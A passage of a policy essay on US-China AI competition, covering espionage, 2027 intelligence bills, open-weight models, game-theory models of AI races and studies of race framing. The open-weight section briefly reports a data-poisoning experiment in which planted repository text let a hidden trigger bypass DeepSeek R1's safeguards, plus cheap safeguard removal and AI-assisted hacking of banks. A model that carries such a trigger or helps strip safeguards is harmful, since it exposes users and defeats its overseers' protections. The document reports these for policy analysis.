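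Mahmood also repeats a belief among industry insiders that foreign governments regularly steal the weights of leading models. No public case confirms it. If it is true, there is more reason to improve computer security but less reason to exclude honest researchers, since the country would have the drawbacks of secrecy without much delay to its rivals.

Historical evidence suggests that stealing technology can help the thief considerably. The economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson matched the records of East Germany's foreign intelligence service with the productivity of its industries between 1970 and 1989. They estimated that the productivity gap with West Germany would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without industrial espionage. Most of the benefit came from a few high-quality pieces of information. East Germany still remained far behind until it collapsed, so stolen technology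 did not make up for a bad economic system. China is much better able than East Germany was to use what it acquires.

The targets in the Ding and Xu cases were private companies' trade secrets, which NSDD-189 never protected as fundamental research. The East German results also support guarding a few valuable secrets well rather than restricting large areas of science. Both fit the Corson panel's conclusion about the Soviet Union.

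Excluding Chinese nationals from American companies might have prevented the theft at Google, because Ding was one, but it would also have excluded a large share of the engineers who built what he stole. Limiting how many confidential files one employee can copy avoids that loss and works against thieves of any nationality.

### Who may take part under the 2027 bills

The House Intelligence Committee relied mainly on exclusion in its bill for fiscal 2027. The bill would bar a national laboratory from receiving National Intelligence Program money unless the laboratory denied entry to every foreign individual from a country of concern, such as China, Russia or Iran.

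The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories range from Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons, to Fermilab, which studies subatomic particles. In fiscal 2023 they gave about 40,000 foreign citizens access to their sites, information or technology, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia. A law that took effect in April 2025 already bars most citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the nuclear weapons laboratories unless the energy secretary grants a waiver. The House bill would put pressure on the other laboratories. Those with valuable intelligence contracts would probably comply, but those with few might give up the money.

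The condition covers entry to the whole laboratory, not just its sensitive parts. An Iranian biologist could lose the chance to study proteins with an X-ray machine because other people did classified work elsewhere on the site. Supporters can reply that a visitor may learn things in the cafeteria or connect a device to the network, and that a complete ban is easier to enforce. These arguments are stronger at Los Alamos than at a laboratory where nearly all the work is open.

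Nationality is also only a rough indicator of loyalty. When Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in December 1942, Fermi was still a citizen of Italy, which had declared war on the United States a year earlier. The committee's summary of the bill mentions no exception for refugees or permanent residents.

The House bill would also bar intelligence agencies from funding universities with ties to specified entities linked to China. A university might then have to choose between a small intelligence grant and a Chinese partnership in an unrelated subject. The House's negotiated text of the wider defence bill would similarly extend an existing limit on Pentagon money for fundamental research with certain academic institutions, and would make the Pentagon's research security programme permanent. These rules leave researchers free to publish but limit whom they can work with,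 a restriction that NSDD-189 does not really address.

The Senate Intelligence Committee was more interested in screening. In its August report, the committee said it remained concerned about Chinese efforts to monitor, disrupt or steal sensitive academic research. It ordered the Comptroller General, who leads Congress's audit office, to examine how well the intelligence agencies help vet Chinese citizens' applications for student and research visas, and to brief the committee within 180 days.

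Screening individuals makes more sense than excluding a whole nationality if the agencies have useful information about them. But a 22-year-old student may have no record that would help identify a future spy. False alarms are a problem here too. If one applicant in 1,000 were a spy, a check that caught 80 percent of spies and wrongly flagged 5 percent of everyone else would flag about 62 innocent people for each spy it found. The audit will be more useful if it counts both the threats the government missed and the good scientists it turned away.

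The Senate bill would also make it easier to punish theft. Section 811 would make it a crime to send trade secrets out of the United States without authorisation. It would treat any enterprise based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea as an instrument of a foreign government under economic espionage law, so prosecutors would no longer have to show that a particular Chinese company answered to the state. Section 808 would remove the time limit for prosecuting certain espionage offences. Such laws can deter thieves without reducing the number of people who contribute to research, though the China Initiative showed that broad enforcement can frighten people who have stolen nothing.

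Other parts of the Senate committee's work would widen access. Section 704 would open the AI Security Center's research test-bed to researchers from companies and universities. They could study the security of AI systems there, including models not yet released. This could let outside experts find errors without making the models public. A similar arrangement may have protected wartime contractors from the drawbacks of secrecy.

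The committee also wrote that giving leading AI companies and researchers faster security clearances, or one-time access to particular secrets, would "dramatically enhance" the country's ability to counter AI threats, but it did not order either. It did tell counterintelligence officials and the FBI to develop a strategy for briefing companies and researchers, including those at universities and nonprofit organisations, and for asking them what they had seen. A researcher without a clearance can learn from a briefing that foreign hackers are interested in a laboratory, but may not be able to learn enough to help.

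In the same report, the committee asked for an annual account of every interim clearance and every other departure from the normal checks, going back to 2017. It also complained that data on how long clearances take are unreliable. The committee seems to want quicker access for AI experts but doubts that the agencies can shorten the process safely. Collecting reliable data on clearance times would be a good first step.

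Section 604, by contrast, would stop the Director of National Intelligence from using the office's coordinating budget to support analysis with nonprofit groups that take money from foreign governments other than the Five Eyes allies (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand). This would reduce the risk of foreign influence but also exclude any think tank with a grant from Japan or Germany.

### Open-weight models

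This dispute is sharpest over open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Developers cannot take the weights back after publishing them. A user can run downloaded weights almost immediately, whereas turning a paper into a working model takes skill and equipment. But the weights reveal much less than a paper does about how the developer trained the model, so a rival may be able to use the model without learning how to build a better one.

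Open weights let universities and small companies study capable models without anyone's permission. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, test its safeguards and publish what they find, which is harder when they can only send questions to a company's server. In July 2024 the US government's telecommunications agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring the risks instead.

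Outside scrutiny is less effective for models than for ordinary software. In 2024 a contributor who had spent more than two years earning the trust of volunteers hid a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used file compression program. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking half a second too long, examined the code and exposed the backdoor. Open participation had let the attacker in, but it also helped Freund find the backdoor. Nobody can read a model's billions of weights the way Freund read that code. Mahmood describes an experiment in which a researcher planted text in public code repositories. DeepSeek apparently used the repositories to train its R1 model, and the researcher could then bypass the model's safeguards with a hidden trigger.

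In November 2026 the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They compared the models' adoption with the spread of Huawei equipment, which Congress eventually spent $5 billion to replace. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one, which was part of a larger system, could take six months.

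Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. This weakens both the Huawei comparison and the fear of dependence, because a company can keep running a model it has already downloaded, whatever Beijing decides. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, and the chairs accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. But companies will want newer models, and the chairs report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. They also point out that a model is harder to trace than a radio on a tower, because people can rename it, adapt it and build it into other products.

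Hacking is a more serious concern. In September, an American developer reported that the newest open model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. According to the chairs, someone could remove the Chinese model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also cite reports that an attacker used a Chinese open-source tool, running on a DeepSeek model, to break into several large South Korean financial institutions. The American decision to restrict Mythos gave defenders some time, but it could not stop a Chinese company from publishing a similar model.

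*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the chairs' 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure, and a national effort to build American open-weight models. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that companies would "ignore security and safety issues" to reduce their initial costs. The chairs' evidence supports building American models at least as well as it supports a ban. Companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and good enough, and a ban would not give them an American model with the same advantages.

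People who worry about Chinese copying can still consistently want American companies to release some models openly, because the harm from a release depends on what China already has. China would certainly use the models. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a chatbot on an early version of Meta's Llama. But China would learn very little from an American open model that was no better than the best Chinese one, and American companies would gain an alternative to Chinese models. Publishing the weights of the most capable American model would give away months of lead, and would also help criminals and terrorists who could not have built it themselves.

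China faces the same choice. Its companies have gained users and influence by publishing their models, but the chairs note that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced ones. Such restrictions would make American companies less dependent on Chinese AI, but they would also make it harder for American analysts to follow. British and American testers could measure Kimi K3's hacking ability within two weeks of its release. If its successor stayed inside China, they would have to rely on spies, rumours and whatever the developer chose to announce.

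## What models of a race predict about safety

If Beijing kept its best AI models inside China, American companies would have to decide how careful to be without knowing how close their rivals were. Economists and political scientists study decisions like this with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Their models are useful for working out which beliefs would lead a sensible government to cut corners on safety, and so how race framing could do harm, but they cannot measure how dangerous the real competition is.

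### The basic model

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an Oxford University report that models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. For example, a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

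A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 minus its enmity, which measures how bad it thinks a rival's win would be. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and each knows the other's capability. The leader's lead is the difference between the two capabilities. The leader can work out how careful to be by considering what the laggard would do:

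1. If the leader chooses a safety level *s*, the laggard can win only by cutting its own safety below *s* − lead.
2. If the laggard does this, its AI works with a probability of just under *s* − lead, so that is its payoff.
3. If the laggard lets the leader win, it gets *s* × (1 − enmity).
4. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if *s* is greater than lead ÷ enmity.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting the laggard to overtake, so it chooses:

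*safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1*

Under the paper's formula, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 when its lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 60 percent. The laggard could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, for a payoff of almost 0.2. If it lets the leader win, it gets 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. If enmity is only 0.2, the leader can choose complete safety.

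| Lead | Safety if enmity is 0.2 | Safety if enmity is 0.5 | Safety if enmity is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The table measures a lead as a fraction of the delay that full precautions would cause. A six-month lead counts as 0.2 if the delay would be 30 months, and as 1 if it would be six months. A lead of 1 is enough for complete safety, even against a bitter enemy. American models are about four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, but nobody knows how long the delay would be, so nobody can say where the United States belongs in the table.

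### How race framing could change the result

Calling the competition a race implies that one side wins and the other is badly harmed, which corresponds to enmity close to 1. Raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 halves the leader's safety for any lead up to 0.5. Officials who talk about a race may also think their lead is smaller than it is. Believing the lead is 0.1 when it is 0.2 halves safety again, so the two beliefs together would reduce safety from 0.4 to 0.1.

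However, the enmity in the calculation is the laggard's. Armstrong and colleagues' model hides this because it gives every team the same enmity. If the United States is ahead, how careful it can be depends on how much American officials think China would mind an American victory, and not directly on American hostility to China. American talk of a race could therefore make the United States less careful by frightening China, or by persuading American officials that China's leaders see the contest the same way. Officials could come to believe this even if China is not racing to AGI, and the public evidence suggests it is not.

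A country may have high enmity because it dislikes its rival or because the technology would give the winner a large advantage. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, illustrated both. They presumed that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its rival had been Britain instead of Germany, and they thought that even bitter rivals would not neglect safety much to build a slightly better fighter jet. Race framing can raise enmity by making China seem more hostile or AI seem more decisive.

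*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts rivalry into the payoffs differently, defining a country's security as its own AI capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" multiplied by its opponent's capability. The paper concludes that competition drives both countries towards the minimum level of safety. But in this formula a country's own precautions do not change its opponent's capability, so the coefficient does not affect what the country should do. The country would choose minimum safety even with a coefficient of zero, because the formula rewards capability and leaves out disasters. Armstrong's model is a better guide to race framing because enmity changes the decision in it.

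Real people seem to take more risks when they are losing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Each race lasted at least five rounds and could end at any time after that. The paper attributed unsafe choices to fear of falling behind, early habits and reactions to the opponent, and found that a race could become dangerous even if the players had no particular taste for risk. This supports the idea that a smaller perceived lead reduces safety, though players in an experiment have much less to lose than governments do.

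### Why more information can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability, and teams that do not know even that. A team might know how many researchers and computers it has but not its own capability, because it does not know how hard AI will be to build. The table gives the chance of disaster when two teams compete, calculated from the paper's formulas. A "spread" of 1 means the strongest possible team is ahead of the weakest by as much as a team could gain by abandoning safety.

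| Spread of capabilities | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row of the table, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand. A team without this information has an even chance of winning, and it cannot tell whether cutting safety would change the result or just make its own victory more dangerous. Once it knows that its rival is close, it has a strong reason to cut safety.

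Learning about a rival's capability can still reduce the risk, as in the middle row. If the two teams learn they are far apart, the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader can be careful. If they learn they are close, both cut safety. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take risks and strong ones are careful, so a dangerous winner is likely only if both teams are weak. This becomes rare as the spread grows, so keeping capabilities private is safer in the bottom row. According to the paper's abstract, danger increases the more teams know about one another, but its formulas support this only in some cases.

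Emery-Xu and colleagues dropped the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. They added a measure of decisiveness, which is how much a small advantage improves the chance of winning. With a score advantage of 0.2, a team wins 55 percent of the time if decisiveness is 1, 73 percent if it is 5, and 98 percent if it is 20. As decisiveness becomes very large, their model gives the same formula as Armstrong's, lead divided by enmity.

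In the model, more decisive races were usually more dangerous, because cutting safety was more likely to change the result. Knowing a rival's capability reduced the risk in races that depended heavily on luck, but increased it in very decisive ones. In the main example, with an enmity of 0.9, the effect reversed at a decisiveness of about 6. The modelers expect research to become more decisive as the remaining steps become clearer, so openness may be safer early in a technology's development and more dangerous near the end.

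Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile gap as an example of dangerous secrecy and the space race after Sputnik as an example of dangerous openness. The second example is less convincing because the American government had foreseen the satellite. They chose both examples to illustrate the model, so the examples do not test it.

An accurate intelligence report about a rival can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous. If American companies learned that China was three years behind, they would know they had time for precautions, but if they learned it was three weeks behind, they might abandon some. Race framing can have a similar effect without new information, because a finish line suggests that even a tiny lead will be decisive.

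### Disasters that are worse than losing

In Armstrong's model, a disaster is no worse than a rival's victory if enmity is 1. A government might disagree, because a country can recover from coming second but may not recover from losing control of advanced AI. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that at most one country can win a race to AGI, but every country could lose from it.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A country that races is more likely to win, but if it wins there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, which can be much worse than losing. A country that pauses can still win, more slowly and without that risk.

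Their formulas show how bad a catastrophe must be for pausing to be worthwhile. Suppose the countries are level, the loser gets nothing, and there is little uncertainty about the technology. If its rival pauses, a country should pause too as long as a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If its rival races, the catastrophe has to be about 8.9 times as bad. Between these figures, both countries prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but neither wants to pause alone.

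Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each side would keep a promise to stop if it believed the other would too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so a promise to stop won't hold without enforcement. They argue that any superintelligence powerful enough to be worth racing for would also be dangerous enough to make the race a mistake.

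*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, compares a country's expected gain from accelerating with the expected harm from the risk this creates. Suppose that coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 50 to 75 percent. Its expected gain is then 2, which is a quarter of the difference between first and second place. If the expected harm from the shared risk is less than 2, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is more than 2, they can settle on either caution or racing.

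In the RAND model, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should always accelerate too, even if the danger is enormous, because one country's acceleration exposes both to the full danger and the other gains nothing by being careful. Roussel and colleagues get a different result because in their model a careful country that wins prevents the catastrophe. The models differ on whether danger comes only from the first country to build the technology or from any country that builds it carelessly.

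A disaster that harmed only the country responsible would make the race safer in Armstrong's model. Suppose that if the leader failed, the laggard survived and could then build the AI safely. The laggard would have more reason to wait rather than take a risk of its own, because staying behind would no longer expose it to the leader's risk. The leader's safety would become (lead + 1) ÷ (enmity + 1). With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, that is 0.6, compared with 0.2 when disasters harm everyone.

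### Safety that does not cost speed

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit. If it reduces speed by only half a unit, the same calculation gives a safety level of lead ÷ (0.5 × enmity), which is twice as high. If safety doesn't reduce speed at all, both teams choose complete safety regardless of enmity.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that well-designed regulation often speeds up innovation, partly because companies know what the rules are. Much of the research he cites concerns environmental regulation, where studies have generally found small effects on competitiveness. AI is different in some ways, since spending three months testing a model before release delays the release. But some precautions help a company compete. Customers prefer a model that follows instructions, and good security makes a laboratory's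 work harder for rivals to copy.

Race framing is therefore most likely to weaken precautions that take time and do not improve the product, such as long tests for rare failures. A government could protect these precautions by reducing how much they slow developers down. In Armstrong's model, halving that slowdown is as useful as doubling the lead. It would probably also alarm the other side less.

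### Races with no single winner

In Armstrong's model, the race ends when one team wins, and only the winner's precautions matter. In reality, the loser may test dangerous systems during the race or finish its own a few months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues let both sides' precautions affect the chance of disaster, and the risk rose, because each country bore the full burden of its own precautions but received only part of the benefit. With an enmity of 0.9 and equal responsibility for safety, countries that did not know their own capability chose only 55 percent as much safety as when only the winner's precautions mattered, unless they had already been choosing the maximum.

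Cooperation can be easier when a race has no finish line. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that keep developing AI and can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at its own steady rate. While the more advanced company is ahead of that research, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. The economists thought their results might also apply to the United States and China.

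If the risk is low, the companies always race. If it is high, racing from every starting point is no longer stable, and restraint can last. In between, either is possible. In one example, safety research moves at half the companies' maximum speed, and the middle range runs from a risk of 0.5 to 1 in the model's units. At 90 percent of the maximum speed, the range would run from 0.1 to 0.2, so restraint would be possible at much lower levels of risk.

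Enmity can also make restraint easier to sustain, the opposite of its effect in Armstrong's model. Fudenberg and Koh do not use the term, but their model includes the damage that one company's progress does to the other's profits. If the risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research, increasing this damage by half in the same example lowers the minimum risk at which restraint can last from 0.5 to 0.25. When each company's progress cancels most of the other's gains, advancing together brings little profit, so both have more reason to slow down. Racing can remain stable too, so the companies still need some way to settle on restraint.

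### Agreements and shared research

The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to each other's visible actions, so one can slow down on the condition that the other does too. This works less well if they can hide their progress, because a company with a secret AI model could build up a lead before its rival noticed. In the middle range of risk, restraint therefore lasts only if companies reveal new models soon enough. Ignorance was the safest condition in Armstrong's model because teams could not make agreements. When teams can make agreements, each needs to know whether the other is keeping its promise.

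In the RAND model, Abraham and colleagues also considered countries that choose their speed repeatedly until AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and slower development has a higher payoff in the meantime than accelerating alone. Suppose that the shared risk in the earlier example lowers payoffs by 1. If there is a 5 percent chance of AGI in each round, the payoff from slower development has to be only about 0.05 higher per round to make caution stable. If the chance is 50 percent, the payoff has to be 1 higher. An agreement would therefore be easiest to keep while AGI still seemed distant, though governments might also see less need for one then.

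Any agreement would also need verification. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might help countries monitor agreements and make binding commitments. But this help might come too late for an agreement about how to develop such AI safely.

The leader could also offer the laggard something in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty involves a similar exchange. But when the rewards for leading are high, such a pact prevents a race only when the gap between the two is of certain sizes.

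Sharing safety methods has mixed effects in Armstrong's model. Suppose the lead is 0.2, enmity is 0.5, and the leader discovers a method that halves how much safety precautions slow development. The leader can choose complete safety if it keeps the method secret. Sharing it would help the laggard compete, and the leader's safety would fall to 0.8. That is still twice the 0.4 it would choose without the method, and sharing would also make the laggard's AI safer if the laggard won.

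In Armstrong's model, sharing advances in capability would shrink the lead and make the race more dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion by assuming that every company publishes all its discoveries immediately. No company can then get ahead, so there is no prize for speed, and each company bears all the danger that its research adds. In Gan's model, companies in this position slow down as much as they would under a common rule.

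In Gan's main example, three companies pass through the most dangerous period of AI development. If they race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under a common rule, it lasts 69 months and the chance is about 4 percent. Gan took the racing figures from another group's judgments and does not present them as forecasts. The conclusion about sharing also holds only if Chinese companies publish immediately, because if only American companies published a discovery, it would help China without removing the prize.

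In Gan's model, one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals only partly slow down in response. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing an industry's resources among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed. With enough competitors, companies race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Treating the United States and China as single players leaves out this effect of the number of companies.

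Competition can also slow development. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that companies may delay releasing a product to learn from a rival's mistakes. If every company waits for another to go first, useful products may arrive too late. The incentive to wait is stronger if safety lessons spread easily and weaker if customers stay with the first product they try.

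### When a lead makes caution affordable

Armstrong's formula seems to support Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that a country can use part of its lead to improve safety. Once the lead is as large as the laggard's enmity, the leader can be completely safe. But capability is fixed before the race begins, so the model describes the benefit of already having a lead and leaves out the risks a country might take to get one. A country that moved ahead by testing less would already have given up the safety that the lead was supposed to provide.

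A larger lead can also make the laggard more reckless. This happens in the model from Roussel and colleagues when a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe victory is good. If the countries are level, they may both pause, which eliminates the risk. If one has a lead of 0.2, it will pause whatever its rival does, but the laggard will race because that is its best chance of winning. The laggard then wins about 38 percent of the time, and the overall chance of catastrophe is about 6 percent, which is lower than the 15 percent when both countries race but higher than under a joint pause.

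Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (*Safety Not Guaranteed*, 2022) found that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard will not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite related work by the same group in which a larger gap between leader and laggard reduced the risk when enmity was low but increased it when enmity was high. A government that wants its lead to improve safety therefore has a reason to avoid telling its rival that coming second would be ruinous.

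Whether the leader slows down also depends on whether it expects its rival to stop racing at some point. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company with a small lead considers waiting until its rival catches up. If both would then advance no faster than safety research, waiting is worthwhile. If the rival would keep racing, waiting would cost the leader only about 1.5 percent of its expected profit, but the added safety would be brief, so the leader races too. If the danger were high enough, a brief slowdown would be worthwhile even against a rival that never stopped.

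Extra time reduces danger only if researchers learn something useful during it. Otherwise, waiting just prolongs exposure to existing systems. In Gan's main example, six more months of safety research would cut the danger from later systems by about 40 percent, though existing systems would add some risk in the meantime. The rate of learning is an assumption fitted to someone else's scenario, but the example helps show why the perceived size of a lead matters. A government that thought it was only one month ahead would expect a month's wait to cut the later danger by about 8 percent, and might decide that this wasn't worth losing its lead.

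## Whether race framing changes safety and governance choices

Game theory can show why a government that believed it was in a race would take fewer precautions, but not whether talk of a race produces that belief or changes what the government does. An ideal test of those effects would give two groups of officials the same facts about Chinese AI, the American lead and the cost of testing models before release, but tell one group that the countries were in a race and the other that they were competing. Both groups would then decide how much testing to require. If the first group required less, the framing would be the likely cause.

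Outside an experiment, the facts and the framing tend to change together. When a Chinese company releases an impressive model, American politicians talk more about a race, but they also have more reason to worry. If a politician then votes against a safety rule, the cause may be the talk, the model or a campaign donor. Speeches and lobbying documents are therefore weaker evidence of cause than experiments, but they come from the people who make the decisions, whereas most experiments use students or members of the public.

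### Experiments

A game's label can change how people play it. In 2004 the psychologists Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had Stanford students play a prisoner's dilemma for money. About two-thirds cooperated when the researchers called it the Community Game, but only about a third did when they called it the Wall Street Game. The economist Tore Ellingsen and colleagues found a similar effect in 2012, but it disappeared when one player could see the other's move before choosing. This suggests that the label probably changed what players expected of each other rather than how much they wanted to cooperate. If race framing works in the same way, it should do the most harm when each government has to guess what the other is doing.

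Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested arms-race messages about AI in 2018, in a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Center for the Governance of AI (2019) published the following January. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. A control group read nothing more. The other respondents read one of three short news articles:

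- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then rated how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI even if this made the arms race worse, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China even if it had to give up some advantages. Only the Musk article had a detectable effect. It reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent but did not measurably increase support for cooperation. The article about staying ahead of China did not measurably change either answer.

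This is weak evidence that race framing is harmless, because the control group had also read about an arms race. Zhang and Dafoe had no group without the framing to compare against. The one positive result is also hard to interpret. The Musk and Hawking articles gave the same warning, so the difference may come from the messenger or from chance. The study made six comparisons (three articles for each of two statements), and even if no article had worked, the chance of at least one significant result would have been roughly one in four. For the null results, each group had about 500 people, which is enough to detect a difference of around 0.18 standard deviations four times out of five, so the study could easily have missed smaller effects.

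Zhang and Dafoe also found that many people did not see military investment and cooperation as alternatives. Of those who supported cooperation, 29 percent also supported more military investment. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05 overall, and −0.12 among those who read the Musk article, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Additional data analysis results*. Someone who accepts that there is a race may therefore still want an agreement with China.

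A more recent experiment on US-China rivalry is much smaller. In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, 42 members of a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, estimated the chances of four kinds of US-China cooperation. About half of them first imagined being president and hearing from advisers that China had achieved an AI breakthrough. This may have made them more hopeful about cooperation, whereas a self-fulfilling race framing would be expected to make them less hopeful. But an experiment of this size can reliably detect only a very large effect, of about 0.9 standard deviations, and it measured whether participants expected cooperation, not whether they would choose it.

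A larger experiment on another subject shows that a short message can change people's support for AI regulation. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans different messages about AI's effects on the environment. A positive message reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies. But most people had probably thought little about AI and the environment before, whereas they have heard about competition with China for years, so a new message about China may change their minds less.

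### What voters choose when safety could cost the lead

Pollsters ask about the trade-off more directly, but few vary the framing. Change Research, a firm that polls mostly for Democratic and progressive clients, surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if that might cede the lead to China. More Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, whether or not the question included the warning about China. In the firm's survey a year earlier, most voters had also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China's progress. Without a comparison between people randomly assigned to each version of the question, the survey cannot show how many people the warning persuaded, but the warning did not produce a majority against regulation.

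Many Americans consider US leadership in AI important. In the spring of 2025, 72 percent of 2,000 Americans rated its importance at six or more out of ten, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). In June 2026, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats said being the AI leader was important. The two surveys used different scales, so the lower figures in 2026 do not prove that opinion changed.

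RAND also found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. It concluded that the worry comes from people's general view of China. If so, tariffs, Taiwan and years of news coverage may influence how hostile Americans feel towards China more than talk of an AI race does.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to choose between sets of rules whose features varied at random. On average, they favoured safety over innovation and international rules over national ones. The study did not test race framing, but its results suggest that voters are an unlikely source of pressure for looser rules. If race framing weakens safety policy in the United States, it probably does so through officials and companies.

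### Abiri's "Regulation Sacrifice"

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, gives the fullest account of how officials and companies use race language. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that an extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that near-term oversight would bring, and he summarizes the strategy as "win first, tidy up later".

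Much of his evidence comes from hearings and from companies' advice to the government in early 2025. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", argued that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic wanted the government to remove barriers to rapid AI deployment, but also to develop the ability to test any powerful system quickly.

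Abiri argues that the Regulation Sacrifice makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow companies down appreciably, and getting to the frontier first adds more security than hurried development takes away. He disputes the first assumption by citing a ranking based on users' preferences, in which the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The ranking overstates how quickly leads disappear. Chinese models were still four to eight months behind in 2026, and a lead that American companies keep renewing can last even if each advance spreads quickly.

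The second assumption is easier to test, because China regulates AI heavily. *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes more than half a dozen binding national rules. The rule for generative AI requires developers to ask a model thousands of sensitive questions before releasing it to the public, and at least 90 percent of its answers must be acceptable to the government. Some companies waited months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI. But over four years under these rules, China largely caught up with the United States. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, does not credit the rules for this. He thinks capital, talent and computing power matter far more than regulation, whether it helps or hurts.

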